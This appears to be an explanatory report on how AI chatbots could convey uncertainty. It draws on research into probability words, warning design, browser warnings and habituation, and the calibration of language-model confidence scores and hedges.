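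The meaning people give a probability word also shifts with the subject. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people gave the same word a higher number when it described a frequent event than when it described a rare one. Severity also affected the number. People took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two were equally common. One explanation is that listeners expect a speaker to soften bad news, so they adjust the number upwards.

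But the effect of severity isn't consistent enough to correct for. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets*, asked 1,003 adults in England how likely they were to get a side effect from a new medicine. Half were asked about dizziness and half about kidney failure. The two groups' expectations differed reliably only when the side effect was described as "rare", and were then higher for kidney failure. Webster and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people gave higher estimates for mild side effects than for severe ones, perhaps because mild ones are more common. A vendor therefore couldn't fix the problem by choosing a weaker word whenever the stakes were high.

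A further problem with "possible" is that some readers put it near zero and others near 50%. Petridis and colleagues describe it as the one notable exception to broad agreement among the 52 expressions that Mosteller and Youtz covered. Kent had already described two senses of the word that may explain the split. In one, "possible" covers everything that is neither certain nor impossible. In the other, it comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible" and means a low chance. A definition of about 40% would be too high for the first group of readers and too low for the second, so a shared vocabulary would do better to leave the word out.

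Negative expressions are also a poor choice. Petridis and colleagues cite two studies in which people translated them into numbers less precisely, or less in line with official guidelines, than positive ones. A chatbot would probably convey its doubt more exactly by giving an answer "about a 20% chance" of being right than by calling it "unlikely to be right."

### Printing the number beside the word

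The most direct remedy is to print the number each time the word appears. In the 2014 study, this raised the share of correct readings from 27% to 40%, so misreadings fell by about 18%. The gain was larger for the most extreme terms, where the share of correct readings doubled.

The Illinois experiment found an improvement of similar size. With numbers in the text, the share of best estimates outside the official band fell from 53% to 41%. The share of participants who put terms in the wrong order at least once also fell, from 64% to 50%. Showing people narrower ranges seemed to help further. Of the ranges these participants gave, 39% lay inside the official band, compared with 22% for participants who saw the full official band. Part of that gain is automatic, because someone who strays slightly outside a narrow range can still be within the official band.

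Most people gave a wrong number even with the right one in front of them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that participants may have let their own beliefs about the climate affect their answers, though the instructions asked only what the authors meant. People would probably do the same with a chatbot, so someone who already doubts an answer may read "likely (80%)" as something lower. This isn't always a mistake, since the user may know things the chatbot doesn't.

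Giving a number generally works better than giving only a word, but adding a word to the number may make it less effective, particularly if the word's official meaning is as unusual as that of "common". Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which 339 people read about the side effects of the cancer drug paclitaxel. Those who saw a European term with its number gave higher estimates for every side effect than those who saw only the number, and four of these differences were statistically reliable. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found less consistent evidence. Of two studies that compared the combination with numbers alone, one had mixed results and the other found no effect. Two others found that the combination led to lower expectations than words alone.

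Readers' expectations can be far off when they see both a word and a number. In a survey by Webster and colleagues, participants read that a side effect was common and might affect up to 1 in 10 people, and 45% of them thought they were likely or very likely to get it. Nobody in the survey saw the number alone, so it isn't clear how much of this was due to the word "common".

Numbers also have limits. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined, only 9% to 50% of people who had seen the number gave the correct probability afterwards. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people often treat round numbers as approximations, and that a figure such as 65% can suggest more precision than the speaker has. Some readers also find percentages hard to use, and may do better with frequencies such as "8 in 100 people". The users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what a chatbot's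 bare percentage was a percentage of.

Numbers have a clearer advantage when a system works in many languages. The 2014 study covered 17 languages, and readers in all of them took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers made their interpretations more alike. Chinese readers depart further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers do, and differ more among themselves. EMA's *Appendix II to the QRD templates for human medicinal products* (2026) gives official side-effect terminology in every language of the European Economic Area. Agreed translations keep leaflets consistent, but they can't ensure that Greek and Swedish readers infer the same frequency from them.

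### What a shared vocabulary would do for chatbots

If vendors agreed on definitions but published them only on a help page, most users would probably keep reading the words as they do now. They would then likely see less difference between good and bad answers than the vendors intended. Suppose the vendors reserved "very likely" for answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, and a user took it to mean 70%. With the costs used for assistants A and B, she would spend 1 unit checking each of these answers, although relying on it would cost her 0.5 units or less on average. If she took "very unlikely" to mean 41%, she would also overrate answers that were almost certainly wrong.

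Vendors could reduce the damage by learning from the existing scales. Budescu and colleagues recommend a small set of terms built on one word, such as "likely" and "very likely", with boundaries taken from studies of how people use them. They would print a range each time and narrow it when the evidence allows, so one statement might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". Because the official words for medical risks are so misleading, a chatbot should give the number for those risks and could drop the word.

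Fixed meanings might still work better in chatbots than in climate reports because people use chatbots far more often. Participants in these experiments saw the terms once and couldn't learn from the outcomes. However, the European terms suggest that people don't learn an official meaning through time alone. The European Commission recommended them for leaflets in 1998. In the English survey 18 years later, 81% of people still thought a "common" mild side effect affected more than 1 in 10 patients. But leaflet readers never see how often a side effect occurs, whereas chatbot users sometimes find out whether an answer was right.

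Chatbots would also be easier to hold to a scale than Kent's colleagues were. Once a system has an estimate, software can pick the matching word every time and add the number. The drawback is stilted prose, and OpenAI and Anthropic now prefer their models to use judgement over fixed phrasing.

The best argument for fixed meanings may be that they make systems easier to check. ICD 203 makes this point about analysts' judgements, which others can later assess for accuracy if their meaning is clear. An outside tester could collect a thousand answers marked "likely (55–80%)" and count how many were right, whereas nobody can prove "probably fine" wrong. This test would work even if most users misread the word, and it would expose a vendor whose numbers were wrong.

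## What makes people notice, understand and heed a warning?

People are most likely to heed warnings that are rare, appear at the moment of decision and make the safe choice easy. The small print under a chatbot's answers meets none of these conditions. Research on labels, signs and web browsers also points to a difficulty for any shared convention, because a common look makes a signal easier to recognise, but people who learn to ignore one message tend to ignore others that look like it.

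### The stages of a warning

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) uses a model that divides the path from warning to action into stages. A source sends the warning through a channel, such as a label or a screen. The reader must then notice it, understand it, believe it and be motivated enough to act on it. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) split noticing into two stages, turning to the warning and staying with it long enough to take in the message. If a warning fails at one stage, the later stages usually don't matter.

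Suppose the daughter with the tablets gets a plain yes, with "AI can make mistakes" in small print below it. She may not notice the warning. In the studies that Wogalter and colleagues review, large bold type, strong contrast, colour and borders made warnings easier to notice. Position mattered too. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using. The chatbot's warning is on the same screen as the answer, but it isn't attached to the sentence about crushing the tablets.

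If she reads the notice, she will understand the words but learn little from them. Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning contain a signal word such as "caution", a description of the hazard, its possible consequences and an instruction for avoiding them. The notice only describes the hazard, in the most general terms. A fuller warning might read: "Caution: I don't know whether these are slow-release tablets. If they are, crushing them can cause an overdose. Ask a pharmacist first."

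A user may believe that AI makes mistakes and still think a particular answer is right. People who know a product well generally see less danger in it and are less likely to notice or obey its warnings. Someone who has used an assistant for months without discovering a mistake is in the same position. People who have been injured by a product, or know someone who has, say they would take more care.

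Finally, the notice gives her nothing specific to do. Adding "check important information" would help a little, but she would still have to decide what is important and where to check it. People are more likely to follow a concrete instruction, such as "open a window", than a general one, such as "use in a well-ventilated room".

Much of the evidence for these stages comes from ratings and memory tests, because researchers often can't expose people to real hazards to see whether they comply. Wogalter and colleagues add that very few warnings in everyday use have been tested for effectiveness.

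### "Danger", "warning" and "caution"

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) recommends four signal words for safety signs. *Safety Signal Words*, from a manual by the manufacturer Atlas Copco, gives their usual definitions. "Danger" means a hazard will cause death or serious injury if people don't avoid it, and "warning" means it could. "Caution" means it could cause minor or moderate injury, and "notice" covers matters unrelated to injury.

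Readers recognise the most and least severe signal words on this scale, but they don't reliably distinguish "warning" from "caution". In Jensen and McCammack's (2004) *Communicating Severity of Hazard with the Signal Word on a Safety Sign*, 59 students rated "danger" as the most severe, "warning" and "caution" as equally severe, and "notice" as the least severe. *Hazard Level Perceptions of Current and Proposed Warning Sign and Label Panels* tested whole sign designs, including their colours and layout, and also did not fully confirm that "warning" ranks above "caution". Wogalter and colleagues report the same pattern in their review of the wider research, and add that Spanish speakers don't understand the English signal words well.

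Even with official definitions, therefore, most readers do not clearly understand the difference between "will", "could" and "could, but less seriously". Vendors that wanted to signal levels of doubt would do better to use two levels that readers can tell apart than four that are distinct only in the standard.

### What browser warnings achieved

Browser warnings provide better evidence of behaviour, because millions of people see them and the browser can record what they do next. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who shared their usage data. Some warned of sites that spread malicious software, and some of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. Others were certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. The table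 shows how often people clicked through, meaning they dismissed the warning and went on to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. This contradicted a view that was common among security experts and based largely on laboratory studies in which most participants clicked through certificate warnings. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, for example because they felt safe there.

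Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings at a higher rate than Firefox users, partly because Firefox saved a decision to trust a site while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who avoids one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox but nine of ten in Chrome. In a later experiment, differences in the warnings' design accounted for a third to a half of the gap.

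Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the changes. The new warning replaced the technical text with two short, plain statements, made the button that leads back to safety bright blue, and moved the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". In a trial, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 30.9% to 58.3%. The new text in the old layout raised it to only 32.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from the layout. After the public release, the share rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, which suggests that novelty was not the main reason for the rise.

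The new text improved understanding much less. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "a hacker might read your email" over "your computer might get malware", compared with 37.7% with the old text. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%. People can therefore heed a warning they don't understand, provided that the safe choice is obvious.

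That success is hard to copy in a chatbot. Leaving a suspicious site is safe whatever the reason for the warning, and the browser blocks the page until the user decides. A chatbot's warning usually appears with an answer the user can already read, and no single action is safe for every question. For questions about medicines, a vendor could make "ask a pharmacist" the most prominent button, or hold back the answer until the user has seen the warning. But people who follow a warning without understanding it will also follow it when it is wrong.

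Few people look for an explanation, either. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. The type of fault affected how often users clicked through warnings in Chrome, which described the fault in the main text, but made little difference in Firefox, which described it on a second screen. If the reason for an AI system's uncertainty matters to the user's decision, it should be in the message itself.

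### How repetition wears a warning out

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation for three weeks. Each weekday, 102 students installed apps from an online store on their own phones and saw about five notices, each listing the permissions an app requested. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. About half the students saw notices that always looked the same, while the rest saw notices whose colours, symbols or animation changed each time.

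Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the group with the fixed design rejected 55% and the group with the changing design rejected 76%. Participants may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted a risky app, but that applies to both groups and doesn't explain the 21-point gap. The wording changed from app to app in both groups, so a new message in a familiar frame was not enough to keep people's attention.

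People pay less attention to a message they have seen repeatedly, so they may miss a specific warning that a chatbot puts where its small print normally appears. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, only 14% of people who had seen a message many times in quick succession noticed at once when its content changed. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure. In the brain scans and eye tracking by Vance and colleagues, attention partly recovered from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over a week.

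Habituation also spreads between messages. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort pictures into cartoons and photographs. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, while others first dismissed 14 routine notices about their score. According to the published odds, about 25% of people accepted a request to share their location when it came first, and about 46% did when it came after the routine notices, which looked much like it. Acceptance rose less for a request to install an add-on, which also resembled the notices. There was no reliable change for two messages that looked quite different from them.

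People responded no faster to a picture of a duck after 14 notices than after none, so tiredness doesn't seem to be the explanation. However, the four security messages differed in their requests as well as their appearance, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of appearance. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study with the same overall result. It adds that the effect may occur even when people can consciously tell the two kinds of message apart, and that a different appearance or way of responding reduces it.

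These results weaken the case for a shared on-screen design. If every vendor used the same amber symbol, a person who had dismissed it hundreds of times in one assistant would probably ignore it in the next. A convention could reduce this problem by requiring serious warnings to look different from routine notices, and by restricting how often systems may use them. It could also require the same wording but let the appearance vary. That would slow habituation, but people would lose the familiar symbol that makes a shared signal quick to recognise.

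Repetition is not the only reason people ignore warnings. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. People gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring them, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The survey may understate habituation, because people can't easily report a process they are unaware of. But it suggests that rarer or more varied warnings would still fail for other reasons.

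### False alarms and labels on everything

Ignoring a warning can be sensible if the warning is usually wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and it flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. That makes 40 correct flags and 190 false alarms, so only 17% of flagged answers are wrong. With the costs used for assistants A and B, checking an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is above 20%, so the user is right to ignore the flag.

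If *q* is the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers that the system flags and *f* the share of right answers that it flags, then

share of flagged answers that are wrong = *hq* / (*hq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

Halving *f* to 10% raises the result to 30%, which makes the flag worth heeding. But if the model then improves so that only 2% of its answers are wrong, the result falls to 14%. A more accurate model therefore needs a more selective warning, or users will have good reason to ignore it. For the tablets, though, even a 14% chance of error would justify calling the pharmacist.

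Browser data fit this account. The most common certificate fault in Chrome caused 56% of certificate warnings, and people clicked through those warnings 82% of the time. Expired certificates caused 18%, and people clicked through those 57% of the time. People also dismissed the most common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, but users who had learned that the common fault was usually harmless would have behaved the same way.

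False alarms can also damage trust in whoever issues them. Weinberger and Felt argue in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a warning the user believes to be false makes the browser less trustworthy without making the user safer. It would therefore be useful for browsers to agree on how long to remember a user's decision about a warning, but Weinberger and Felt found four policies among eight major browsers.

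California's Proposition 65 shows how over-warning can make warnings less useful. The 1986 ballot measure requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. A business that omits a required warning risks heavy fines, while an unnecessary warning costs it very little, so businesses often warn as a precaution. The notices appear on furniture, in hotels and in parking garages. A shopper comparing two lamps that both carry the label can't tell from the label which is safer, or whether either poses a meaningful risk.

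AI vendors have an incentive to put a notice under every answer, because a notice is easy to add and may help a vendor defend itself if someone acts on a mistake. A convention that only required warnings would strengthen this incentive. Also limiting the share of answers a system may flag, or requiring vendors to publish how often flagged answers are wrong, would counter it.

### Testing a symbol before adopting it

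Safety engineers test whether people understand a symbol rather than assume it is clear because its designers understand it. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014), also known as ISO 9186-1, sets out a method for measuring how well a symbol conveys its intended meaning without accompanying text. ANSI's standard for safety symbols, Z535.3, also covers comprehension testing. In an open-ended test, people see a symbol and say in their own words what it means, and judges mark their answers.

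Wogalter and colleagues report that the minimum share of correct answers in symbol comprehension tests is 67% under ISO and 85% under ANSI. They attribute the ISO figure to a 1988 standard other than ISO 9186-1, which is presented as a testing method. IIID's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* confirms the 85% figure from a draft of the ANSI standard. The draft also allowed no more than 5% "critical confusions", misreadings that could lead to harm, such as taking a symbol to mean the opposite of its intended meaning.

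These misreadings count separately because they do more damage than a failure to understand. Suppose a medicine box shows a tablet being crushed, with a line through the picture. A carer who can't make sense of it may read the leaflet or ask someone. A carer who overlooks the line will take the picture as an instruction and confidently crush the tablets. Two symbols could each be understood by 85% of people, even if the other 15% were puzzled by one and dangerously mistaken about the other.

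The climate panel's probability terms would fail these criteria, since only 40% of readers understood them even with numbers beside them. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues believed that "high confidence" means the system has already checked the answer. That would count as a critical confusion because it discourages checking. One interview can't show how common this misreading is, but a test with a few hundred people would show whether more than 5% share it.

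Multiple-choice tests can overstate how well people understand a warning, because people can guess from the listed answers. In the browser survey, about half of the respondents chose the right answer from two options, which is about what guessing would produce. According to In Compliance Magazine's *On Your Mark*, the 2022 revision of Z535.3 dropped multiple-choice testing as outdated.

IIID's guide says a few messages are very unlikely to reach 85%, and ISO allows explanatory text beside a symbol that can't stand alone. Wogalter and colleagues note that pictures work best for simple, concrete ideas. "The system is unsure" is abstract, so a shared symbol for it would probably need words as well. Passing the test would show only that people understand the symbol when asked about it, and they might still overlook or ignore it in use.

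### From signs to conversation

The findings on attention should apply to chatbots with little change, because they concern how people respond to repeated and similar images on a screen. The findings on false alarms should too, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the technology. It is less certain how findings about fixed messages apply to a system that can write a new warning for each case.

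A chatbot can name the medicine, the person taking it and the particular risk in its warning, while a product label has to suit every buyer. There is some reason to expect this to help. In one study that Wogalter and colleagues cite, people complied more often with a warning that included their own name, and in others, explicit consequences made people take a hazard more seriously. Users who don't understand a chatbot's warning can also ask it to explain. But a warning written in the same style as the rest of the answer may not stand out, and a warning that is different every time is harder to test in advance, because testers would have to check a sample of the system's warnings instead of approving a single text.

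Unlike a browser, which warns people about someone else's website, a chatbot warns them about itself. Wogalter and colleagues report that the source of a warning affects how much people believe it. Users might think a system that admits a weakness is more honest, or they might read the admission as legal self-protection, as a few of Kim and colleagues' participants did with hedges.

The same fault can cause both the mistake and the missing warning. Firefox and Chrome check sites against a separate list of dangerous addresses, so a malicious site can't switch off the warning about itself. If a chatbot wrongly classes the tablets as safe to crush, it has no basis for warning the daughter. The more she trusts it to flag uncertainty, the more a missing warning will reassure her. A second system that compared the answer with the medicine's official leaflet could catch some of these errors, because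 its warning would not depend on the first system's confidence.

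## Can one confidence label mean the same accuracy in every model?

Two vendors can give "high confidence" the same meaning only if each tests its own model and sets its own cut-off, because models that report the same confidence can differ widely in how often they are right. A label's accuracy also varies by subject, so one that is reliable in mathematics may not be in law.

### From a score to a label

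To label answers by confidence, a vendor first needs a score for how confident the model is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main ways to get one. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns as it writes, from agreement between repeated answers, or from a number the model states when asked. A second model can also read the answer and judge how confident it sounds.

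Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each. One common score for an answer of *n* tokens is the *n*th root of the product of their probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.71. Taking the root stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. But the score reflects how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be true, so a right answer that could be phrased in many ways may score lower than a wrong one with a single natural phrasing. Outsiders can't always calculate the score, and Tao and colleagues give none for the Claude models they tested.

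The vendor can measure agreement by asking the model the same question, say, ten times and counting the matching answers. If eight match, the score is 0.8. This takes about ten times as much computing as asking once, and software has to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will also score 1.0. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 takes much less computing, but the rating need not match how often the model is right.

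The vendor therefore corrects the scores using questions with known answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a standard method called Platt scaling, which works on the logarithm of the odds:

corrected log odds = *w* × raw log odds + *b*.

The vendor chooses *w* and *b* so that the corrected scores fit the test results as well as possible. For an overconfident model, the best fit might be *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. Odds of 9 to 1 (90%) then become 3 to 1 (75%), and a score of 99% becomes about 91%. As long as *w* is positive, the answers stay in the same order of confidence, so the correction can improve calibration but not discrimination.

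Next, the vendor divides the corrected scores into bands and labels each one, such as "high" for 80% or more, "medium" for 50% to 80% and "low" for anything below 50%. Readers may still understand these labels differently, as they did with the climate panel's terms.

Vendors can make different choices at every step. One might correct stated numbers using school exam questions while another corrects agreement scores using its customers' questions, and both could truthfully call their labels calibrated. Even two teams that say they use token probabilities may mean different things. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) used the probability of the letter that marks the chosen option, while Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response. Müller and colleagues found that the training that turns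 a raw model into an assistant usually pushes nearly all the probability onto one option, making the scores less informative. Tao and colleagues found that such training improved both calibration and discrimination in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The different scores may explain part of this disagreement, so a standard based on token probabilities would have to specify which probabilities to use.

### What calibration error leaves out

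The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the weighted average gap that Steyvers and colleagues calculated for people's estimates. For *N* answers, with *n*<sub>b</sub> of them in confidence band *b*, the formula is

calibration error = sum over all bands of (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Band | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution |
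|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Medium | 30 | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| High | 50 | 92% | 80% | 12 points | 6.0 |

The calibration error is 9.5 points, most of it from the answers a user is most likely to trust.

A confidence label can have zero calibration error and still be useless, as when a model labels every answer "70%" and is right 70% of the time.

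The choice of confidence bands also affects the measured calibration error. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 60% confidence and 50 at 80%, and 70% of each group is right. With a separate band for each group, the error is 10 points. With one band covering both, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. Calibration errors published by different vendors are therefore comparable only if the vendors use the same bands.

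Müller and colleagues warn that a low calibration error can reflect an easy test. A model that always reports 95% has an error of 2 points on a test where it gets 93% right and 40 points on one where it gets 55% right, though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on either test. Tao and colleagues judged the confidence of the 80 models by their wording. Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, had a calibration error of only 6 points, but its discrimination was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 nano had an error of 25 points but a discrimination of 78%. A vendor could get a useful label from GPT-4.1 nano by correcting its scores with Platt scaling, but no such correction would help Phi-4-reasoning much. Calibration and discrimination were almost unrelated across the 80 models, so vendors would need to report both under a standard.

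### One cut-off, two accuracies

Suppose models C and D both label an answer "high" when its raw score is at least 80%. Each has given 100 such answers:

| Raw score | Right answers from C | Right answers from D |
|---|---|---|
| 80–89% | 34 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| 90–100% | 56 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Whole "high" band | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

With the costs used for assistants A and B, an answer is worth checking if it has less than an 80% chance of being right. The user should therefore rely on C's "high" answers and check D's, but both have the same label. Raising D's cut-off to 90% would increase the share of its "high" answers that are right, but only to 77%. If D can't pick out a group of answers that are right 90% of the time, it shouldn't use the "high" label.

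Correcting the scores doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose both models are perfectly calibrated, but C's "high" answers mostly score around 95% and D's around 82%. "High" answers would then be right about 95% of the time in C and 82% in D, although neither vendor has made a mistake. A shared cut-off on corrected scores guarantees a minimum accuracy, but not the same accuracy in every model. Narrower bands would bring the two closer, but users would have more labels to learn.

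Models of similar accuracy differ in this way. Tao and colleagues gave 80 models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that ranges from physics to law. They asked each model for a number for its confidence and told it to express any doubt in words. A Llama model then scored the wording. The table shows six models from different vendors that got between 77% and 79% of the questions right.

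| Model | Calibration error of stated number | Calibration error of wording | Discrimination of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 8.1 points | 9.7 points | 77% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11.2 | 16.6 | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 11.9 | 11.8 | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 13.1 | 12.2 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 17.6 | 16.6 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 17.7 | 16.2 | 74% |

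The error in stated confidence is more than twice as large for Gemini 2.0 Flash as for Grok 3, and a buyer couldn't have inferred this from the models' accuracy. All six models are now several generations old, so the ranking may have changed. The figures are also approximate because they exclude replies that ignored the required format, which made up 17% of replies on average.

### Which score works best?

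Tao and colleagues found that wording worked best on average among the three scores that need only one answer, beating stated numbers and token probabilities by about 10% on both calibration and discrimination. Müller and colleagues didn't test wording, but they collected 685,000 long answers from up to 20 models with downloadable weights on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Stated numbers clustered around a few high values and bore no meaningful relation to accuracy in ordinary assistants, though they did somewhat better in models that reason before replying. Agreement between ten repeated answers gave the best calibration.

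Tao and colleagues' own data also support agreement. For Qwen3-32B, agreement had a calibration error of 8 points, compared with 22 for wording and 23 for stated numbers, and its discrimination was 82%, compared with 71% and 69%. For the smallest Qwen3 model, wording discriminated better than agreement, but this seems to be a side effect of the method. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the model that judged their wording gave low confidence to those replies, many of which were wrong.

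The quality of the scores also depends on the vendor. Müller and colleagues found that reasoning improved the token probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral models still put nearly all the probability on one option. The differences depended on the vendor rather than the model's size or design, so the researchers suspect they come from the vendors' training methods, which are mostly secret. If so, a correction for one vendor's models may not work for another's.

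### A hedge's record changes with the subject

A vendor could skip the scores and simply count how often the model is right when it uses a particular hedge. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define a hedge's confidence in this way. For a hedge *W*, a set of questions *D* and a model *M*,

confidence(*W*, *D*, *M*) = right answers containing *W* / all answers containing *W*.

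If GPT-4o writes "fairly certain" in 100 answers and 85 of them are right, the phrase has a confidence of 85% for that model and those questions. This figure doesn't depend on what people think the phrase means. A model could use "perhaps" for the answers it is most likely to get right and still be informative if it did so consistently.

To test for consistency, Liu and colleagues had seven models answer questions from seven sets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law, and include one hedge in each answer. They measured how often answers with each hedge were correct in one part of a set and used that rate to predict accuracy on another part. The calibration error averaged 8 points. When they used the rate from one set to predict accuracy on a different set, the average error rose to 18 points. For GPT-4o, it rose from 9 to 12 points, and for a small Mistral model from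 11 to 25. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave an average error of 17 points, which was worse than using hedges within one set but slightly better than using them across sets.

Even the order of a model's hedges, ranked by accuracy, changed from set to set. The average correlation between rankings was 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order on every set and about 0 would mean unrelated rankings. A user who learned that "fairly certain" answers are right more often than "likely" ones in medicine could find the reverse in law.

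Small samples might explain some of this. The main analysis included hedges that a model had used as few as ten times, and at ten uses the margin of error is about 23 percentage points. But when Liu and colleagues kept only hedges with at least 100 uses, the average correlation was still 0.21. A better explanation is that a hedge's accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. On question sets where a model did well overall, its hedged answers were also accurate.

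The overall accuracy of answers with a given hedge depends on the mix of questions tested. Suppose answers with "probably" are right 90% of the time in mathematics and 65% in law. A test with equal numbers of each gives 77.5%, while one with nine mathematics answers for every law answer gives 87.5%. Neither figure is much use to someone with a legal question, where the accuracy is 65%.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each hedge stands for a steady level of the model's own confidence in newer models. They measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers instead of by accuracy. Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, the hedges were usually steady within a set but much less so between sets. Predictions of GPT-5's confidence based on a hedge's record were off by an average of 11 points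 within a set and 26 points between sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gaps were 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which makes stability easier to achieve and less useful.

The order of the hedges looked more stable in this study, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged answers. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a separate category, and most models were consistently more confident when they didn't hedge. Without that category, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A convention that distinguished only between "unsure" and everything else would therefore be easier for these models to follow than one with five graded phrases.

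In both studies, the researchers told the models to hedge. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, looked at what models do without that instruction. They gave five models with downloadable weights 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 6% of those answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

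In the study by Sadi and colleagues, about 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so the hedges were somewhat informative. Only 36% of hedged answers were right, so the hedges should help readers on balance, according to the break-even points calculated from Kim and colleagues' experiment. But discrimination was only 56%, because the models rarely hedged. Most models scored above 70% in the study by Tao and colleagues, where the prompt asked for precise hedging. The two studies used different questions, and Sadi and colleagues asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Still, the contrast suggests that a label tested with special instructions may perform much worse in a product without them.

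Models from the same vendor also differed, so how one model behaves doesn't reliably predict how the vendor's next one will. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, 81% of wrong answers had no hedge, compared with 61% in Gemma 4 31B.

### Making the wording match

Yeh and colleagues tried to correct the wording after the model has answered. Their system first estimates how confident the answer sounds and adjusts that estimate with Platt scaling. It then looks up hedges that convey the adjusted level and has a language model rewrite the answer to include them. If a model gives an answer flatly but such answers are right only 70% of the time, the system might add "I think it's probably".

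Rewriting the models' stated confidence reduced calibration error by up to 58% in tests with five models and three sets of questions. That best result applies to questions of the same kind as those used to work out the correction. The rewriting doesn't change the answer itself, so it gives users a better warning about a wrong answer but doesn't fix it.

The system's list of hedges came from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and other language models judged how much confidence each phrase conveys. The results therefore show that the new wording matches accuracy as language models read it. Only a test with human readers would show whether people read it the same way.

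The design suggests that vendors could share one list of phrases with agreed levels of confidence, while each vendor works out its own correction for each model and subject. The correction can start from token probabilities, agreement or wording, so a standard could let each vendor choose which of these scores to use, as long as the finished labels pass the same test.

### How scoring rewards guessing

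Vendors will not put much effort into signals of doubt if those signals lower their models' test scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary tests do lower the scores of models that express doubt. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so the best strategy is never to abstain.

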